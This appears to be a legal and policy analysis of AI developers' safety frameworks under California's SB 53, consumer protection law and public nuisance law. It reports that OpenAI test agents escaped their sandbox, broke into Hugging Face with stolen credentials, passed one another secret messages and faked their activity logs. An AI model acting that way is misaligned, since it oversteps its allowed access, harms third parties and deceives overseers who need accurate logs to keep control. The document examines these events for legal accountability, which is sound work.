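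In another passage, under the heading of long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that it would require a misalignment safeguards report if a model had High ability in any of the areas it tracks. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex regardless of how autonomous it is. But the sentence appears in a table of responses to particular abilities, so OpenAI may have written it assuming that the model is autonomous. A further passage is worse for OpenAI because it lists a lack of autonomous ability among the claims the company can make to show that it has guarded against a misaligned model. This suggests OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence, rather than treat it as a reason to skip the report.

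On the text alone, the Midas Project's reading is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. A more sceptical view is that the framework was too loose to break. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing which actions the document demands and which it merely encourages or allows. OpenAI does call the listed safeguards "guidelines", but the disputed item begins with the word "require", and a court could enforce it even if the rest of the document guaranteed very little.

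### Doubt about the model itself

Under its own reading, OpenAI complied with its framework only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's AI testing centre saw it make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour but a greater ability to commit sabotage than in any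 model it had tested before. Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied primarily on inability. However, Apollo's tests were short and took place in a simple simulated setting.

OpenAI handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High ability in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model did. It also could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked it. The first assumption triggered safeguards against misuse by customers, while the second meant OpenAI did not have to apply a safeguard to its own use of the model. The framework does not require the same caution in both cases, so the difference is not a breach in itself. But even a court that accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework would have to decide how much evidence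 of low autonomy was enough.

### Who bears the cost of an unclear promise

SB 53 does not specify how to read an unclear framework, so OpenAI could appeal to courts' tradition of reading penal laws narrowly, which keeps people from being punished for breaking a rule they could not have understood. That reasoning fits badly here because it protects people from unclear rules imposed by a legislature, whereas OpenAI wrote this rule and was free to correct it. OpenAI explained its intention in the system card on the day of release and promised to make the wording clearer in future versions, instead of revising the framework. Nolan reports that the Midas Project thinks any clarification should have come before the launch.

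The invented developer Larkfield set its biology threshold at a score "a quarter above" the browser group's 44, which naturally means 55. L4 scored 62, which is above that threshold. If Larkfield announced at the launch that it had always meant a quarter of the 100 available marks, the threshold would be 69 and L4 would need no filter. If a court simply accepted a developer's account of what it had meant, Larkfield could decide, after seeing the results, what it had promised.

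A court can still consider what the developer intended, and records from before the dispute would be the best evidence of that. It would help OpenAI considerably if its Safety Advisory Group had applied the autonomy condition in earlier discussions of the table, but the explanation would look more like an excuse if nobody had mentioned the condition until GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly ready. Without such records, the fairer default is to hold the developer to the ordinary meaning of its words, since no one else had a chance to make them clearer.

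OpenAI disclosed its interpretation of the ambiguity and the limits of its monitoring, so it would be hard to show that it had misled anyone about either. But if the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI still committed a violation by not following its framework, and its disclosure could only reduce the penalty.

Gallagher describes similar arguments at other companies. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had carried out additional ones. Numerical thresholds don't always prevent these disputes. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI's framework ruled out releasing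 a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such questions before a release. In California, it is up to the Attorney General to bring a case afterwards. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Attorney General has since sued OpenAI under general law over its safety promises, but as of early December 2026 no authority appears to have ruled publicly on either of the Midas Project's claims.

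## California's lawsuit against OpenAI: safety promises judged under general law

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July. (An agent is an AI system that can take a long series of actions by itself to complete a task.) Bonta relied on two older laws that apply to any business: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers false advertising and many other abuses, and the law of public nuisance. Neither requires a developer to have a safety framework, but a company can break the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, whether in a framework, a system card or a blog post.

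### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. Switching off filters is common in such tests, as in the graduate trial of Larkfield, the invented developer, but it makes containment more important. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software from public libraries.

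The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get further into OpenAI's research network. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 17,600 actions, according to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.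 OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. They agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, although the staff's knowledge could matter more in court.

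### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The statute, in AGORA's copy, recognises four kinds of incident:

| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
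|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack is a listed cause, but the known damage was nowhere near the scale the law requires |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known death or injury |
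| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Agents that fake their own logs are plausibly deceiving the developer to evade its monitoring. It is harder to say whether they also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

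Snow gave his opinion before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. This statement is true but doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category.

Even if OpenAI had no incident to report under SB 53, it still had to follow its framework and avoid false statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* therefore goes too far in reporting that the attack fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules. Whether OpenAI met those duties is a separate question. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

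On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not another episode that California alleges, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

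### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's case. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state's central claim is that OpenAI's actions did not match what it told people. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the sandbox was flawed and that nobody was overseeing the tests properly. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

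Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Later in the complaint, according to Headwaters Wire, he alleges more specifically that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. Under SB 53, OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework is not its legal framework, since it published a separate document to comply with that law. That answer is much less useful against a claim of deception, because OpenAI published both documents and a false statement in either could mislead people.

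Attorneys general from several other states had raised similar concerns. In a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. They added that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026).

California says the attack was not an isolated failure. According to J News Network's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state alleges that the company publicly reported only a fraction of these incidents. The total does not measure how serious each incident was. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and the state complains that it received little beyond public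 information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The state wants an injunction to stop the alleged violations. It also wants OpenAI to repay money to those affected, give up profits, remove the public nuisance and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. There are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so a single violation could cost $5,000.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He listed steps OpenAI had taken since the attack, including publishing two reports on it, notifying affected organisations, strengthening safeguards and creating a process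 for disclosing similar incidents. OpenAI had not responded in court when the suit was announced.

None of this addresses whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. A company accused of misleading the public about its own problem cannot defend itself by showing that other companies have the same problem. Showing this could help OpenAI more against the claim that its testing was unreasonable, if nobody in the industry knew how to contain such models. The later improvements could also persuade a judge to reduce a penalty or narrow an injunction.

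### Is SB 53 part of the case?

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base a claim of an unlawful practice on a violation of almost any other law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes an earlier private suit in which the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. Bonta could similarly argue that OpenAI committed an unlawful business practice by violating SB 53.

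It isn't clear whether he has done so. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of the Civil Code. The opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53, and press coverage of the filing does not list it among the grounds. But a plaintiff need not name a borrowed law in the caption, so the complaint could still rely on SB 53.

The case can succeed without SB 53. The state opens by alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered people, and it could prove both without showing that any document met SB 53's definition of a framework.

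SB 53 leaves the older laws in force, but OpenAI might argue that the legislature chose which incidents to regulate and left this one out. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1999, in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, holding that a law protects a business from an unfair competition claim only if it actually permits the conduct or bars the lawsuit. Under that rule, SB 53 does not permit an agent's escape just because it does not require a report of one.

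### Why general law can reach further

The maximum of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's $1 million, but courts may find many more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, which had violated the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law by marketing pelvic mesh implants misleadingly. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted individual marketing communications as violations.

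Suppose Larkfield had emailed 20,000 Californian customers its false claim that it assessed L5 in full accordance with its framework. SB 53 might treat the email as one false statement, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If a court counted each copy as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum would be $50 million. OpenAI's maximum penalty also depends on how the court counts violations. If it found one violation by each defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted one for every Californian who saw a misleading assurance, the total could be very large, though judges must also consider how serious and deliberate the violations were and what the company can afford.

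The injunction could matter more to OpenAI than any money it has to pay. The Unfair Competition Law expressly lets the Attorney General seek one, but SB 53 does not. A judge could order OpenAI to stop claiming that its sandboxes are secure until it has tested them, or to stop running certain experiments without live monitoring. If courts let the Attorney General base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of SB 53, a developer's failure to follow its own framework could also lead to an injunction.

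To prove public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, whether or not the developer made a promise. A developer could therefore be liable even if its framework was vague or did not mention sandboxes. In an unusual 2017 case, a California appeals court used public nuisance law to hold three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million.

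OpenAI has good arguments against applying that law here. It can argue that the attack harmed one company, that it is over, and that the risk of another is speculative. California answers that the danger continues, and says it fears escaped agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and banks. A judge would have to decide whether the danger from future tests is real enough to count as a nuisance now. That question did not arise in the paint case, because the paint was already on people's walls.

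General law also lets more plaintiffs sue. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but on 12 November four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties, and they must show that they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023, however, that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to.

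### How a broken promise becomes deception

In the 1990s the United States had no general privacy law, and websites wrote their own privacy policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, could not make most websites promise any particular level of privacy. But it could enforce the promises they made, under a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that dates from 1938. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

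The FTC's case against Google over Buzz, a social network, shows how this works. Google said in its privacy policy that if it used information for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected, "we will ask for your consent prior to such use". In February 2010, Google launched Buzz inside Gmail. Buzz used information from people's email accounts to build their networks, and by default could reveal whom they emailed most. The FTC alleged that this was a new purpose, that Google had not asked for consent, and that the policy's statement was therefore false. It also alleged that some users who declined to join were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway.

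Google settled in 2011 and paid no fine. The settlement order banned it from misrepresenting its privacy practices, exposed it to fines if it did so again, and required a privacy programme with independent audits for 20 years. A year later the FTC accused Google of breaking the order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their devices. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

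A safety framework resembles an early privacy policy, since the company chooses what to promise and publishes it for others to rely on. Florida has already sued OpenAI over its safety claims. The state's Attorney General filed the case in June 2026 under Florida's deceptive practices law and for public nuisance. The complaint opens with a picture of a web page on which OpenAI describes how it reduces risks to users, followed by the words "Not so", according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

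The FTC has started its own inquiry. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas were part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

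A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. But the FTC could compare a company's internal records with its published safety claims, as it compared Google's conduct with Google's own policy. If the FTC found deception, it would usually start with an order like Google's and fine the company only for breaking that order.

### Which sentences count as promises

Courts generally ignore vague praise and statements of ambition, because reasonable people don't treat them as facts. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected Hewlett-Packard shareholders' claim that the company's ethics code was misleading because its chief executive had violated it. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational", since it described how staff should behave without asserting that they always did.

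Parts of a safety framework are like that, but others describe specific actions a company takes or will take. The sentences below come from Larkfield and the two OpenAI documents.

| Sentence | Could it support a deception claim? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield: "We run the graduate trial before every release." | Yes. It describes a specific practice, and records will show whether Larkfield followed it. |
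| Larkfield: "Our test sandbox has no route to the internet." | Yes. It is a factual claim that an engineer can check. |
| OpenAI: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | Probably. It describes a regular practice without exceptions. |
| OpenAI: it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Only in an extreme case, for instance if it never considered using them. |
| OpenAI: it will apply "appropriate safety mitigations" | Rarely. It might if OpenAI had applied none, or knew that they did not work. |
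| Larkfield: "We believe L5 is safe to release." | Possibly. It is an opinion, but it would mislead if nobody at Larkfield held it or had looked at any evidence. |
| Larkfield: "We aspire to the highest standards of safety." | No. Nobody could test whether it was true. |

Context can make a vague sentence more definite. "We use robust monitoring" might be too vague by itself, but a customer could reasonably understand it to mean that someone would notice if hundreds of agents attacked another company for two days. SB 53 may also make frameworks harder to dismiss as aspirational, because it legally requires large frontier developers to comply with them. Readers therefore have more reason to believe that a developer follows its framework than that Hewlett-Packard followed its code, which was a guide for its staff.

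A developer could object that a framework isn't advertising, since few people choose a chatbot after reading one and OpenAI published its newer document partly because the law required it. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar question in *Kasky v. Nike* in 2002, after Nike had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech when it makes them to protect its sales, and that the Unfair Competition Law can then apply. That reasoning fits OpenAI's assurances to customers better than it fits a technical appendix for researchers, and the state would have more trouble showing that the appendix influenced anyone's choices.

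To win on monitoring, Bonta will need to identify a statement by OpenAI that is definite enough to be proven false. OpenAI can point to the word "guidelines" in its Preparedness Framework and to its February disclosure about the limits of its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave readers some warning. But the disclosure concerned one earlier model. If the state can show that OpenAI later gave a false assurance that it kept its experimental models under constant oversight, the disclosure would not excuse that assurance.

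## Frameworks revised before a release

If a new model does not meet its developer's safety framework, the developer can delay the release or change the framework. California's law, New York's law and the EU Code of Practice all let developers change their frameworks, and none requires an official to approve the new version first.

### The rules on changing a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material". It also sets no standard for the justification, so pointing out that competitors don't follow a practice would probably be enough to justify dropping it.

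A developer can bind itself to a stricter procedure, because its framework has to describe how it handles updates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic treats that policy as voluntary, but if Larkfield, the invented developer, made the same promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, releasing a model under an unpublished version would breach the adherence duty, even if the 30-day rule allowed it.

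New York's lawmakers took most of the amended RAISE Act from SB 53, so developers can expect broadly similar treatment there from January 2027. New York's demand for detail could still require amendments that California does not. A company that accepts a weaker filter need not amend a Californian framework that mentions only "a filter", but it has to amend a New York version that gives the figure of 95 per cent. DIGIT, the state's new AI office, could also use its power over reporting to ask for earlier notice of changes.

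The EU rules go further. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to record how and why they made each update, with a version number and date, and to give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. They must also assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or they are failing to follow it. The assessment must cover each time they failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and why. The updated framework must still be "at least state-of-the-art", whereas SB 53 doesn't limit how far a developer may lower its own requirements.

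### A Monday change and a Tuesday release

Suppose Larkfield has finished a new model, L6. Larkfield's framework requires the model's filter to block 95 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests, but the company's best filter blocks 91 per cent. On Monday 1 February 2027 the safety committee follows the framework's procedure for updates and lowers the requirement to 90 per cent. Larkfield releases L6 on Tuesday. It publishes the revised framework on Wednesday 3 March, the thirtieth day after the change, and explains that some of the requests in the set were harmless.

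California's Attorney General could argue that Larkfield had to comply with the framework on its website. Under SB 53, developers must publish and comply with a single framework, and until 3 March the only one the public could read required 95 per cent. On that view, Larkfield was in breach for 29 days.

Larkfield would answer that the 30-day deadline would have little purpose if a change had no effect until publication, because a company could publish on the day it wanted the change to begin. Larkfield's reading fits the text better. The developer "makes" a modification and publishes it afterwards, and the penalty is for failing to comply with "its own" framework, so Larkfield probably never breached the adherence duty.

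Larkfield would struggle to keep the change quiet, though, because by Tuesday it must publish a transparency report summarising what it did to fulfil the framework. If it writes that "L6's filter meets the standard in our framework", the sentence is true of the new version, but anyone who checks the website will conclude that the filter blocks at least 95 per cent. That is a good example of a materially misleading statement about compliance. Larkfield would be much safer reporting the 91 per cent and disclosing that it had lowered the requirement, but then the remaining 29 days would be of little use to it.

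If the committee had met on Wednesday, Larkfield would have released L6 in breach of its framework, and nothing in SB 53 allows a later revision to cure the breach. The case could therefore depend on the minutes of the meeting. Larkfield also could not avoid publication by restoring the 95 per cent requirement on 2 March, because the act makes no exception for temporary changes.

If Larkfield has signed the EU Code, it must give the AI Office the new framework by Monday 8 February. The Office should learn of the weaker filter earlier, from the Model Report, which is normally due by the day of release. Larkfield may also have revised its framework too late, because a signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Larkfield could argue that this rule applies only to the original framework, since the Code covers updates in a separate measure that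 has no waiting period. That argument would be weak, because the two-week requirement would achieve little if a signatory could rewrite the confirmed framework just before a release, and the Code calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of reducing risk.

| | Who learns of the change, and when | Was Larkfield in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The public, by 3 March | Probably not, unless it made a misleading statement in the meantime |
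| New York | Probably the same, unless DIGIT has required earlier notice | Probably the same, as far as the rule on changes follows California's |
| EU | The AI Office, from the Model Report on Tuesday and the framework by 8 February | Probably of the Code's two-week rule; of the AI Act only if the weaker filter left a systemic risk without adequate mitigation |

### OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025

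OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day. The new version added that OpenAI might lower its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

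OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Anyone OpenAI's filter refuses can use the other model. But the clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If every developer had such a clause, each could lower its standards to just above the worst developer's and still truthfully say it was more protective than that rival.

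The clause made no difference to the models released the next day, because OpenAI found that neither had reached High in any category it tracked. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category, saying it would handle that risk through its usage rules and other policies. This change was more relevant to the release, but the old text would probably not have blocked o3 either, since it allowed the release of models rated medium and OpenAI had rated o3's predecessor, o1, medium for persuasion. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to OpenAI narrowing its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models and leaving this out of its published list of changes.

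A clause of this kind may also let a developer lower a safeguard without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days of a modification, because a developer using a power already in its framework is following the framework rather than modifying it. The public would then depend on the developer's own promise to announce the change.

### Anthropic's footnote on insiders, May 2025

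Anthropic's policy at that time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, had one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of a model's weights. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models needed only ASL-2. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

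Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended the theft standard. The only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, which a footnote defines as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the threats, but the footnote limits this to employees who neither have nor can request such access. The standard therefore doesn't cover engineers who work with those systems every day, who are among the people best placed to steal the weights.

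Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not significantly affect the risk. For AI research, it was worried about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't generally depend on theft.

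Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply. The timing supports him, because the standard was about to apply to a model for the first time. Anthropic's explanation is also incomplete, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards, the outcome Anthropic said it was trying to prevent.

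That still doesn't prove that Anthropic needed the change to release Claude Opus 4. The old wording was loose, and the company may always have read it as excluding engineers with access. An internal security assessment from early May would help settle this. If it found that the company could not stop such an engineer, and treated that as a failure to meet ASL-3, Greenblatt is right.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* concerns a different promise. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it had models that needed ASL-3. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledged this in the changelog, writing that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, which would "add unnecessary complexity". The summary on its website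 describes the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards, but does not mention that the old promise was removed. Obsolete later updated its article to note that a marked-up copy linked from that page discusses the change.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish both the modified framework and the justification for the change "clearly and conspicuously". It might therefore have required a slightly more prominent explanation than one that appears only in a linked document.

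### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It removed the central promise of earlier versions, that Anthropic would not train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since amended the policy four times but kept the same structure.

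| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A released model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| Training a stronger model before security is ready | Pause training | No general duty to pause: delay in those two situations only; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
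| A model that could dramatically speed up AI research | Security against theft by state-level attackers, at minimum | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal work; security against such attackers is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Weapons covered by the thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Reports on risk | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, with key material published | Regular public reports on overall risk, with outside review in some cases |

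The competitors in the first row matter most. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It also promises to delay until its own protection is at least as good as its rivals' if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which many people would consider the most likely situation.

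Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

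The argument is serious, but it would apply almost all the time. Developers have had competitors at almost every moment since 2023, and they will probably have one whenever a safeguard turns out to be expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions", meaning that a company would hurry to build its safeguards because it could not proceed without them. A company that can go ahead anyway has less reason to hurry. Anthropic wants its new public roadmap of safety goals to create some of that pressure, though it says the goals "are not hard commitments".

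*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it wouldn't keep.

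One requirement was close to taking effect when Anthropic revised its framework. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would have triggered the ASL-3 standard for protection against theft, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. Crossing it would have demanded little more of the company, which already had ASL-3 protections and had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The next threshold up carried a more demanding requirement, security against states, which Anthropic seems to have removed before it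 had to comply.

SB 53 was already in force. Anthropic had written when it published its compliance framework that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

That holds only for commitments in a document that the law covers. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework, so in its view the rewrite was not a modification under SB 53. Even if the policy did count as a framework, Anthropic would have satisfied the 30-day rule, because it published version 3.0 and its reasons for the changes on the day the new version took effect.

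Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the most cynical reading of the rewrite, that Anthropic wanted to avoid ever having to stop. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, without revising a framework or justifying the decision to anyone.

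### A threshold reworded in July 2026

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly since the rewrite. In version 3.0, the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI as a whole or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. If ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the threshold requires roughly an 81-fold increase in a year.

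On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if a shortage of money for computing would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again. Although the tools would have had an enormous effect, Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates, and a steady pace might continue. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

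METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered models as of 15 July, a week later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a model is that close to a threshold, small changes of wording can decide whether it has crossed. METR's finding doesn't show that the July change did so. To find out, someone would have to apply the wording of version 3.3 to the same models. Anthropic made that comparison possible by keeping the old versions online and listing the changes to its thresholds in its *Risk Report* (2026).

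### Telling a correction from an escape

Some requirements should be dropped. Anthropic's first policy called for a round of testing every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had produced rushed, lower-quality tests. Under SB 53, the delay would have been a violation, and revising the policy later would not have changed that. But the explanation is believable because it concerns how well the tests worked and because Anthropic volunteered the embarrassing failure.

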